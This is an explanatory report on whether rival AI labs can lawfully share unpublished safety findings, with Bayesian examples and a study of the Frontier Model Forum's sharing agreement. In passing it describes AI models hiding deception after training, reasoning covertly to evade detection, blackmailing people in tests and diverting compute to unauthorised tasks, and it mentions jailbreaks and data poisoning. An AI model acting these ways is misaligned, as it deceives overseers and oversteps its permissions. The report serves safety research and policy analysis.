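# Sharing safety findings between rival AI developers under antitrust and confidentiality constraints

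## What AI labs know and do not publish

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems fail, how people could use them to cause harm, and which methods make them safer. Much of it happens inside the companies, or labs, that develop the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These labs compete with one another. They publish part of what they learn about safety and keep the rest in internal code, documents, experiment logs and discussions. Any attempt to pool these internal records would have to take account of antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may tell each other, and trade secret law, which protects what a company takes care to keep confidential. The labs' own AI models now do some of the research too, and they can draw on the internal records of the lab that runs them. It is unclear whether rival labs could lawfully and practically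 share enough to reconcile their models' predictions.

In a hypothetical case, two labs each ask a research assistant, meaning an AI model that proposes, runs or judges research, whether a certain way of training models against deception is worth a month of computing time. The first lab's assistant advises against it because it has the log of an earlier attempt, in which a team at the lab found that the model only learned to hide its deception better. The team told no one outside the lab. The second lab's assistant recommends the method because the published literature contains two encouraging papers and no failures. Neither assistant has reasoned badly, but the second lab spends a month rediscovering the first lab's unpublished result.

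The two assistants differ in their research prior, which is what a researcher, human or AI, expects to be true or worth trying before seeing new evidence. Suppose both initially gave the method a 50% chance of working, and that a sound method fails its first trial 20% of the time and an unsound one 90% of the time. The failed trial then lowers the first assistant's estimate to 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 18%. The second assistant's estimate stays at 50%, or rises because of the two papers. These figures are invented, and how far real assistants diverge would have to be measured, but any failure that is more likely for a bad method than for a good one lowers the first assistant's estimate.

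### Four layers of safety knowledge

A safety finding is anything a lab learns about how its models fail, how they could cause harm, or which methods make them safer. These findings fall into four layers, and those in the deeper layers are harder to write down.

Headline results are the most public part of what labs know. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document that accompanies their release, reports that both models match or exceed the earlier Claude Mythos 5 across the company's internal cybersecurity tests. Outsiders can read these results but don't get all the tests, and the risk report linked from the card is redacted.

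Labs publish some of the methods, datasets, code and prompts that produced their results. Anthropic has published Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models, and a method called inoculation prompting, in which trainers show a model examples of cheating together with prompts that ask for cheating, so that cheating does not become a habit. Labs keep other artefacts internal. Microsoft AI (2026) described developing internal safety benchmarks for its model MAI-Thinking-1 and using them to track progress.

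A negative result is a finding that a method did not work. Labs publish a few. The same Anthropic index lists "Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models", a paper on whether models can reason about malicious tasks while evading detection. That failure was good news because the researchers were looking for a danger that current models did not show. By comparison, a safety method that works poorly makes a less attractive paper.

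The last layer is tacit judgement about what tends to work, such as which benchmark gains vanish on a larger model or which training settings cause trouble. Colleagues pass it on by talking, but at OpenAI some of that talk is now with coding agents, AI models that write and run code with some independence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that attendance fell during 2026 at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and that one team stopped holding them. Traffic in a main technical support channel also fell. OpenAI staff say the agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure.

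### Why findings stay inside

The fullest public discussion of why AI labs keep some safety research internal is the forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* and its comments. Its author collected accounts from current and former lab staff, and is confident that the practice exists but much less sure of the reasons.

Most unpublished safety findings probably stay unpublished for mundane reasons. Writing a paper takes weeks that a team could spend on the next model, and much useful safety work consists of small engineering improvements that nobody regards as a contribution to the field. A lead researcher at Anthropic told the author that staff are "generally very free to publish" but weigh the usefulness of a paper against the effort. Negative results are presumably the least likely to be published, because they take as much work to write up properly as successes and earn less credit.

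Labs may also withhold safety findings because they are commercially valuable, though this explanation is more contentious. A lab may like being the only one with a safe product, or want a head start if regulation tightens. A safer model is also often more useful. One commenter objected that customers will pay for a model that behaves well in their own office, but hardly for a lower risk of global catastrophe, which would affect them whichever supplier they chose. On this view, labs have little commercial reason to withhold findings about catastrophic risk. The author replied that the two kinds of safety are hard to separate, because a model that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks is both a warning sign of something worse and a nuisance that businesses would pay to avoid. The commenter accepted this example, and the author's point seems right for any method that makes models more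 reliable in general.

The self-driving car industry offers a precedent. The forum post relays interviews by Sandhaus and colleagues (2025), who found that people in that industry regarded safety knowledge as a competitive asset and were reluctant to share crash data. Some also feared that the way a company collects and labels its data would reveal how it builds its models.

Review by lawyers, press officers and managers can also delay or prevent publication. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to convince several colleagues before publishing. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that publishing took more steps than before, and that papers raising a problem without solving it were especially difficult to publish. A lab might also keep quiet about a safety technique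 that it finds too expensive to use, since people would ask why it doesn't use it. There is some basis for this caution. One commenter recalled that Anthropic received hostile press coverage for reporting that Claude had blackmailed people in tests, though it was the only company that had published such results.

The danger of misuse is the reason for not publishing that outsiders accept most easily. A working jailbreak, a prompt or technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid, helps criminals as much as it helps defenders. Another reason is that some safety work can make models more capable. One commenter gave the example of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise models on tasks too hard for people to check, and said it makes up a large share of the labs' safety research. Some researchers also worry that models trained on descriptions of misbehaving AI will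 come to behave that way.

It is harder to say how much research the labs keep internal, because the evidence is testimony from current and former staff, who disagree. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 of its safety work that "most of the work which is done isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of OpenAI's research on existential risk is published. Both may be right, since French-Owen was mainly describing practical work on problems such as hate speech and prompt injection. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, recalled pushback on several projects that drew attention to existential risk, while Gao acknowledged that his own freedom might not be typical. The post lists a study of publication rates over time as future work, and without one, any estimate of the unpublished share is a guess.

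Some unpublished knowledge still spreads between labs. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff said that breakthroughs "diffuse around informally", which helps labs whose employees live in the same city. The author doubts that these breakthroughs reach labs in China this way, and puts more hope in formal bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association through which labs share some safety information.

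### How the internal record reaches an assistant

An unpublished finding can shape an AI research assistant in three ways. Developers can train the model further on private text and code. They can use reinforcement learning on internal tasks, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Or they can leave the model unchanged and give it documents when it is used.

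Google has documented the first route in detail. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes "Gemini for Google", a version of Gemini that the company's engineers use internally. Late in the model's initial training, Google mixed in about a trillion tokens (word fragments) of private material: code, reviewers' comments and the edits made in response, design documents, an internal question-and-answer site, and timelines of what engineers searched for and opened while they worked. It then fine-tuned the model on employees' logged interactions with internal tools. In a blind trial with 29,000 developers in September 2025, the customised model needed 23% fewer iterations per turn than ordinary Gemini, and the code that developers accepted from it was about 17% more likely to survive into the final submission. Some developers assigned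 ordinary Gemini looked for ways to leave the experiment.

The customised model is a tool for software engineers, and Kini and colleagues do not list records of safety experiments among the data categories. Still, the case shows that a company can put its institutional habits into a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. However, one dataset of reconstructed reasoning steps later interfered with the model's use of tools, and Kini and colleagues concluded that early training data "can establish priors that conflict with post-training". heise online's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models*, citing the magazine *The Information*, reports that Google does not intend to release such internal models, because they contain trade secrets.

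Other companies have disclosed less. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company may use data from employees' work with internal-only models, and its model training notice lists "Data we generate internally" among the sources. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* mentions information that its "human trainers and researchers provide or generate". These phrases are broad enough to cover both casual chats and logs of failed alignment experiments. Meta has gone further in collecting data from its employees' work. Roytburg (2026), relaying a Reuters report in *Fortune*, describes software on US staff computers that records mouse movements, keystrokes and some screenshots as training data. These recordings could capture judgement that employees never wrote down.

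European law now requires developers to summarise their training data, but the summaries are a weak source on what labs leave unpublished. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* found 80 summaries, many of them vague or incomplete, and 46 models with no summary.

There is less public evidence on the second route. Microsoft AI includes safety training in its reinforcement learning, but that training teaches a model when to refuse a user and has little to do with which experiments the model expects to succeed. Kini and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning on agents' own work from their scope. A lab could in principle turn its past experiments into exercises and reward a model for predicting their results. That would be the most direct way to give an assistant the lab's research prior, including negative results, but none of these accounts describes doing this.

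Supplying documents at the time of use is the easiest route to confirm. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an assistant that searches the company's Slack messages, Google Docs and Notion pages, reads the code behind each data table, and saves corrections for later questions. Research, finance and engineering staff use it for data analysis. It draws only on material the employee has permission to see, so two employees may get answers based on different documents.

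An account by Karel D'Oosterlinck of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), is a closer match to safety research. Before an unfamiliar experiment, D'Oosterlinck has the coding agent Codex read the relevant Slack discussions, fetch colleagues' experimental branches of the code and pick out useful changes. Codex then sets up the experiment and makes "a bunch of hyperparameter decisions" (choices about training settings). A rival's assistant, however capable, would have to make those choices without access to the Slack discussions.

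### Research by AI agents

An assistant's expectations matter more as people stop making every important decision themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, found that agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, extended the approach to ten kinds of failure, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

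Each run began with four agents surveying the literature. Five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a single failure in a small open model. An agent would read the survey and the scores so far, rank a few candidate methods, write up its first choice and train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. It posted the outcome, good or bad, to a forum that the other four could read. For each test the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

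closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of scores on three to five tests, so a method scored zero overall if it left any test unimproved. They disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities and used a monitor to bar agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour.

For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method won on all seven, overtaking the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals averaged 20%, although the agents' lead over the best human proposal was much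 smaller. The comparison was uneven because the researchers had up to eight hours and no chance to revise, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and therefore partly luck.

On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals used variants of one published technique; on power seeking, 95% belonged to one family. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature. When they removed the literature survey from a sycophancy run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, and without the shared forum it fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each condition was run only once, so these numbers are suggestive at most, but they fit the view that what agents can read, including one another's failures, affects how well they do. Starting from a human researcher's idea made no difference when 30 runs with one were compared with 30 without.

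Because each experiment took only half an hour, agents working on two of the failures could switch to another family of methods once it scored better, and a mistaken prior set them back only an afternoon. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only during days of autonomous work, where each test is slow and expensive, and they propose training models to forecast which experiments will succeed. A wrong expectation would then waste much more time and money, so it would help to know about a rival's unpublished failures. Some questions have no reliable test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research on hard-to-judge problems could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. A prior based on one lab's partial record is a plausible source of such errors.

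The work already reaches commercial models. In an early trial, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours devising training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. This closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. People there still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. For now, an assistant's research prior probably mainly affects smaller choices, such as which setting to use or which variant to run first.

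### Five sample items

Lumping all safety knowledge together hides large differences in what a lab could hand to a competitor. Five items cover the range.

| Item | Layer | Main reason to hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that works on current models | Methods and artefacts | Misuse |
| A test result on an unreleased model | Headline results | Bad press, or a hint about a coming product |
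| The record of a failed alignment method | Negative results | Effort of writing up; it spares a rival the same expense |
| A training codebase | Methods and artefacts, with some tacit judgement | Commercial value |
| A planned release date | None | Commercial value |

The codebase belongs to two layers because its default settings and abandoned branches preserve years of decisions that nobody explained. Of the five items, it comes closest to tacit judgement, which has no document of its own. The release date is on the list, although it is not a safety finding, because safety staff can hardly discuss test deadlines without touching on it and because it is the kind of fact that competition authorities least want rivals to exchange. The failed method is the item the two labs in the hypothetical case needed.

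## How the research priors of labs' AI assistants differ and what would reconcile them

A researcher could measure how much two labs' assistants differ by asking both labs' internal models to predict the results of a few hundred unpublished safety experiments, then putting the same questions to versions of those models that had no exposure to private material. No such study appears to be public. Outsiders can hardly run one because labs don't release these models, and neither lab can run it without the other's model. The closest study is Google's comparison of ordinary Gemini with its customised version, but Kini and colleagues did not report whether the two differed in which experiments they predicted would succeed.

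The indirect evidence is mixed. Models from rival companies make similar mistakes and propose similar research, so their priors may start out more alike than their separate origins suggest. But training on new documents changes what a model treats as true, and each lab has different documents.

### Similar mistakes and similar ideas

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so shared mistakes are a better test of how alike they are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while choosing randomly among the wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, run by Hugging Face and covering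 349 models, the match rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Twenty models that rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions also tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction.

Sharing a developer had a surprisingly small effect on how often two models agreed. On Helm it added about 2 percentage points to a pair's rate of agreement, while pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13 to 14 points more often. On Hugging Face the effects were closer, at about 7 points for a shared developer and 5 for accuracy. If agreement has kept rising with accuracy, today's leading models resemble one another more than the models in the study did.

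Random choice is a weak baseline, though. Exam writers choose wrong answers that will tempt people, so two human candidates would also pick the same ones more often than chance predicts. Exam questions also mostly test public knowledge, which every company's training data contains. We can therefore learn a good deal from the results about what assistants have in common before they see any private record, but very little about what happens afterwards.

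When two labs check each other's conclusions and their assistants agree about a method, part of the agreement may come from an error the assistants share. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

AI-generated research ideas show a similar narrowness. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 ideas using five language models and five agent frameworks, the software that lets a model search the literature and plan. The ideas clustered more tightly than human papers in the same research area and stayed much closer to the agents' starting literature than later human work did. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports a common prediction that researchers' analytical choices will become more correlated the more they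 rely on one underlying model. Its subtitle describes its own agents as "methodologically diverse, empirically consistent", so different methods need not lead to different findings.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) hints at where private knowledge might matter. It compared more than 90,000 proposals, which six models wrote from a snapshot of the literature frozen at 2025, with what the same four research communities published in 2026. The models took up the tasks and methods that people were working on, but rarely arrived at the concrete approaches people went on to pursue. In a blinded review, experts marked the proposals down most on expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which counts against the models having spotted something people missed.

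One possible explanation is that choosing a concrete approach depends on unpublished experience, such as knowing which version of a technique has already failed on a large model. *IdeaTaste* does not test this. If the explanation is right, two labs' assistants would tend to agree about which problems matter but disagree about which version of a method to run. Assistants probably now have the most influence on the choice of version.

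### What training on documents does

*Believe It or Not* (2025) describes synthetic document fine-tuning, in which researchers have one model write many documents that take a false claim for granted, then train a second model on them. Before training, Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B rated the documents in most subject areas as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents that opened with an explicit warning. Training on them still changed its beliefs, and afterwards it rated documents on the same subject as more realistic than it had before.

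A lab's real experiment logs probably influence a model at least as much as documents it can tell are fake. Training on private logs could therefore plausibly make two assistants' priors diverge, even if they began nearly the same. Exchanging documents also carries a risk. In the result above, the model absorbed claims regardless of how credible they were, so an assistant trained on a rival's files might adopt the rival's mistakes along with its evidence.

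Judgement about research is harder to learn than facts about the world, but models can learn it too. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) uses records of agents working through long tasks. The researchers asked a model to choose between two directions the work could have taken, and scored its choice against the recorded outcome. They then trained a student model to choose better. It improved on tasks it had not seen, and its advice raised the working agent's success rate from 14.6% to 33.7%. Every lab's experiment logs contain many such records, which its rivals don't have.

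### Judging safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models' judgement about AI safety research, whereas most of the studies above concern general knowledge or research in other fields. It does this by having them choose which of two proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, one of which asked what research could help anticipate attacks that existing tests had never covered. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher had scored the two at least two points apart and was strongly confident after the discussion.

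Researchers who had not taken part in that discussion agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reached 60%. The rest scored between about 41% and the high fifties, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with so few pairs. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among those near chance, although both were leading models on general tests of AI agents.

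A model with a low score may still be good at research. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments beat human proposals when they could test their ideas, and the preferences of ten researchers are only a stand-in for the truth. Baig and colleagues traced some of the errors to models giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%.

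TASTE compares models with people, so it cannot show whether two labs' models disagree with each other. It does suggest that models' expectations about safety research change easily. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order in which a model saw the two proposals, its stated probability shifted by up to 25 percentage points. If an assistant's predictions shift that easily, a relevant entry in its lab's records would probably change them too. Anyone comparing two labs' assistants would also have to separate real disagreement from the effects of presentation order.

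Before any discussion, human researchers agreed on which proposal was better 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion raised agreement to 68% among judgements they held with strong confidence. Across all judgements, agreement after discussion was 49%, so discussion did not help overall.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the causes of disagreement. The most common cause, at 23%, was a difference in empirical priors, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. Another 9% of disagreements arose because one researcher did not know of relevant earlier work. Labs might settle both kinds by exchanging evidence. A further 21% arose because researchers gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty, which sharing data would not resolve. The rest included misreadings and confusing text. If assistants disagree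 for similar reasons, which nobody has shown, pooling the labs' records would remove perhaps a third of the disagreement.

### A worked example

The kind of exchange that would bring two assistants' beliefs together is easiest to calculate using odds. A probability of 0.80 that a method works is the same as odds of 4:1, and new evidence multiplies the odds. A result that is four times as likely if the method works as if it doesn't turns odds of 1:1 into 4:1.

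Suppose two assistants start with the same prior odds of 1:1 on a method. Lab A's private results favour the method 4 to 1, and lab B's count against it 4 to 1. The table shows each assistant's resulting odds and how each of three later events, taken separately, would change them.

| Event | Assistant A | Assistant B | Ratio of A's odds to B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private results only | 4:1, or 0.80 | 1:4, or 0.20 | 16 |
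| A new public result favours the method 4 to 1 | 16:1, or 0.94 | 1:1, or 0.50 | 16 |
| The labs exchange all their private results | 1:1, or 0.50 | 1:1, or 0.50 | 1 |
| Lab A shares its success and lab B shares nothing | 4:1, or 0.80 | 1:1, or 0.50 | 4 |

The public result raises both assistants' odds by the same factor, so A's odds remain 16 times B's. After four results in a row as favourable as the first, A would stand at 0.999 and B at 0.985, and both would recommend the method, although the ratio between their odds would be unchanged. But this requires four strong experiments that agree. If the next public result were equally unfavourable instead, the two would return to 0.80 and 0.20. Exchanging the old results closes the gap at once and needs no new experiments.

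The last row is closest to how science normally works, since successes get published and failures mostly do not. B's assistant reaches the right answer because it has both labs' results. A's assistant stays too confident. An assistant at a third lab that had no results of its own and heard only of A's success would also be too confident, moving to 0.80 when the combined evidence supports 0.50. A could learn something from B's silence if it knew that B had tried the method, but labs rarely announce experiments in advance. Of the five sample items, the record of the failed alignment method therefore does the most to reconcile priors, and the planned release date does nothing.

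Reconciling priors means combining the evidence behind them, which can give a different result from averaging them. The two assistants meet at 0.50 here because their evidence happens to balance. If both labs had independent results favouring the method 4 to 1, each assistant would start at 0.80, and a full exchange would move both to 16 to 1, or 0.94. Their estimates would match before the exchange, but both would be too low given the labs' combined evidence.

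The calculation assumes that the two sets of results are independent and that both assistants give each result the same weight. The second assumption could easily fail. B's assistant might count A's success as evidence of only 2 to 1, perhaps because A tested the method on a small model. It would then move to a probability of 0.33 (odds of 1:2), while A's assistant moved to 0.50. The labs could reduce this gap by sharing details of the experiment, including the model's size and how A measured success. A one-line report that the method worked would not reduce it.

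### Exchanging conclusions instead of documents

Internal documents contain much that a lab would not want a rival to see, so it would be convenient if two assistants could tell each other only their conclusions. A theorem by Robert Aumann gives some reason to think this could work. *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proves that two people who start from the same prior and update it correctly must assign the same probability to an event if their probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's figure, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. This holds even if they have seen entirely different evidence and neither reveals it.

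Aumann's theorem shows that such people must end up agreeing, but not how they get there. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), by John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis, describes a procedure in which two people with a common prior take turns announcing their probabilities, and each revises after hearing the other. If each could have observed only a finite number of different things, they reach the same probability after a finite number of rounds.

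In the worked example, one round is enough. A's assistant announces 0.80 and B's announces 0.20. Each knows that the other started from 1:1, so each can work backwards from the figure to the strength of the other's evidence:

pooled odds = (A's odds × B's odds) / shared prior odds = (4 × 1/4) / 1 = 1

Both assistants move to 0.50 without either lab showing the other any logs. Dividing by the prior odds matters whenever they are not 1:1, because otherwise the assistants would count their shared prior twice.

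The method assumes that the evidence is independent, but for AI labs it often will not be, because ideas spread informally between them. If both assistants are at 0.80 because of the same experiment, which one lab ran and the other heard about from a new employee, the formula gives 0.94, although a single result supports only 0.80. The two figures would be the same if each lab had run its own experiment. To distinguish these cases, the assistants would have to say which experiments their figures rest on, and that would already disclose part of the internal record.

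Even honest and perfectly rational assistants can agree too soon. Suppose a method is safe only if two features of a model are both present or both absent. Lab A knows whether the first feature is present, and lab B knows whether the second is. If each feature is as likely to be present as absent, each lab's assistant gives the method a 50% chance of being safe. The assistants exchange these probabilities, find that they agree, and stop, although combining the two labs' findings would settle the question. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis recognised that exchanging probabilities can lead to a different answer from exchanging the evidence.

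In theory such cases are rare. If the first feature were present 51% of the time instead of 50%, B's figure would depend slightly on what B had found, and A could infer the finding from that figure. Real assistants are far too imprecise for this, because changing the order of two options can shift their answers by 25 points.

The theorem's requirement of a common prior is also hard to meet, because two companies' models differ in their public training data and training methods as well as in the private records they have seen. When B's assistant reports 0.20, A's assistant cannot determine whether B's has strong evidence against the method or was trained to be sceptical of methods of that type. The similar mistakes that Kim and colleagues found suggest that the priors are often close, but the theorem requires them to be identical.

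A probability also covers only the question that someone asked. In the first section's hypothetical case, the log of the failed attempt records that the model learned to hide its deception better. A year later, that observation might help a team design a monitor for hidden reasoning, but the figure of 0.20 for the original method would not. The labs could also exchange a probability for the monitor, but someone would first have to think to ask for it, and the lab that needs the information is the least likely to know it exists. A training codebase is an extreme case because its value lies in thousands of small decisions, which no single question covers.

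There is also some evidence about how models use verdicts that come with little explanation. Baig and colleagues showed models examples of researchers' scores and comments before testing them, which helped some models and not others. The models' written justifications showed that they often relied on shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. An assistant given a list of a rival lab's conclusions might likewise learn what the rival favours without learning why.

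Labs can therefore share conclusions instead of documents when a question is well defined, because each lab knows roughly what the other's answer is based on. A later section covers the practical question of whether one lab's assistant could answer a rival's questions through a trusted intermediary.

### Shared evidence and separate bets

Some philosophers of science would question whether labs should want their assistants to agree. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Kevin Zollman simulated scientists choosing between an established method, whose success rate they knew, and a new one that was slightly better. In each round, every scientist used whichever method looked better to them, then updated on their own results and their contacts' results. Communities arranged in a ring, where each scientist heard only from two neighbours, settled on the better method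 more often than communities where everyone heard from everyone, but they took longer.

Early results can mislead. If a new method does badly at first by chance and everyone hears about it, they all go back to the old method, and nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. In a ring, where each scientist hears only from two neighbors, some haven't heard the bad news and keep using the new method. Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) gives the history of stomach ulcers as an example. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s.

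*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's model with a wider range of settings and found that poor communication helps only when the problem is hard to learn about because the community is small, each scientist collects little data per round, and the new method is barely better than the old. Outside that range, fully connected communities were about as reliable as the others and reached the answer faster. On this evidence, Zollman's result does not support a general defense of secrecy in science.

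None of these philosophers was writing about AI labs' assistants, so what follows is inference. Some safety research may fall inside the narrow range because there are few leading labs, a test on a large model can cost too much to repeat often, and many methods probably offer only a small improvement. A lab may run hundreds of copies of its assistant, but if they all share one prior and one set of records, they will tend to give up on a method together, so the community is effectively smaller than the number of agents. But when experiments are quick, like those of Chen and colleagues' agents, an agent can run many trials and soon recover from an unlucky one, so there is little reason to keep results from it.

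Zollman's later paper also weakens the case for leaving things as they are. He found that a community can keep pursuing several approaches if it limits communication or if its members start with extreme beliefs. When both conditions held, the members never settled on the better method. Labs that share little, and whose assistants have strong expectations from private training, could have the same problem.

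A simpler way to keep useful variety is to separate what an assistant believes from what it works on. Zollman's scientists always use the method they think best, but a lab can direct its assistant to work on something else. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a scientific community may do better if some of its members pursue the less promising theory. Suppose two labs agree, after sharing everything, that one method has a 60% chance of working and another has an independent 40% chance. Each lab can test one method, and a test shows for certain whether it works. If both labs test the favourite, they have a 60% chance of finding a method that works. If they test different methods, the chance rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.6, or 76%, even though their beliefs are the same.

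Reconciling priors in this sense only brings the assistants' forecasts into agreement. After a full exchange, both assistants in the worked example would give the method a 50% chance, but lab A might still pursue it because it already has working code, while lab B might use its computing time elsewhere. Each lab would know the case against its choice.

Keeping records secret may not produce much variety in what labs' assistants propose. Chen and colleagues' agents, working from the same public literature, nearly all proposed variants of one technique for reducing sycophancy. An assistant that could read another lab's record of where that technique had failed would have a reason to try something different.

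## What the Frontier Model Forum's agreement lets rivals share

A rival's assistant can use a lab's record of a failed method only if some arrangement allows the lab to share it. The best-documented arrangement between rival labs is an agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. It covers information about attacks on AI models and about the models' dangerous capabilities. Jailbreaks clearly fall within its scope, but most evidence about which alignment methods work does not.

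### From mandate to agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, says the Forum would advance safety research and evaluations and build a public library of solutions. The founders also tasked it with setting up secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI safety and risks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum.

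The sharing agreement came 20 months after the mandate. The Frontier Model Forum explained in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, published on 28 March 2025, that it had spent the past year working with members' experts and lawyers to define what the firms could tell each other and arrange legal protections. Meanwhile, it had taken the easier step of helping to notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaking vulnerabilities and OpenAI published reports on malicious users. Such notifications get a finding to the right people quickly, but they give rivals little information that they could not eventually read for themselves.

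The 2025 agreement goes further because it covers unpublished information. Sharing is voluntary, so a rival cannot infer much from a member's silence.

The Forum is small. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which also had to fund its work on best practices. Each member has one seat on the board, and at least four of the six directors work in policy or public affairs. Because the Forum has so few resources, the labs' own security and safety teams presumably do most of the work of deciding what to send and using what they receive.

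### Members and absentees

The six signatories are Amazon, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Just Security, a site on national security law and policy, points out that the members do not include SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, or any startup or smaller company. No Chinese developer is a member.

The entry conditions may explain some of these absences. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* rules require a firm to show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, acknowledge publicly that such models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. The firm must also support outside safety research, have review processes that could delay or stop a release, and help pay for the Forum's work for at least three years. A startup might lack the resources to qualify. It is not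 publicly known whether SpaceXAI has ever applied.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, announced plans for a pilot to extend the channel to companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and for further channels to governments. The Forum was still working on this expansion in May. In June its director, Chris Meserole, told a US House subcommittee that the Forum had six members, all party to the sharing agreement (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

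There has been no sign since then of a new member or a wider agreement, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed neither as of September. In November the Forum released a system for rating jailbreaks, along with supportive statements from five members. Meta was not among them, but this is weak evidence that it has left, and the Forum has not announced a departure.

Three of the members are also planning a safety standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that they modelled it on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms on the industry's behalf, and that it would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety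 incidents and certifying auditors. Meserole had advised Congress in June to build on existing channels instead of creating new ones. The two bodies need not overlap much, though, because standards for reporting incidents would not by themselves give one lab access to another's findings.

### Three categories of information

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, gives the fullest account of what members may share. Shared information must relate to one of three categories of risk. The Forum's standing page for the channel, *FMF Information Sharing*, uses the same wording, which has hardly changed since the agreement was announced.

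Vulnerabilities are weaknesses or exploitable flaws that may compromise the "safety, security, or intended functionality" of frontier models. The Forum's examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (crafted to make a model go wrong), data poisoning (planting harmful material in training data) and other attempts to get past safeguards.

Threats involve "the unauthorized access or manipulation of frontier AI models". A lab might share who is attacking, how they get in, or what technical traces they leave.

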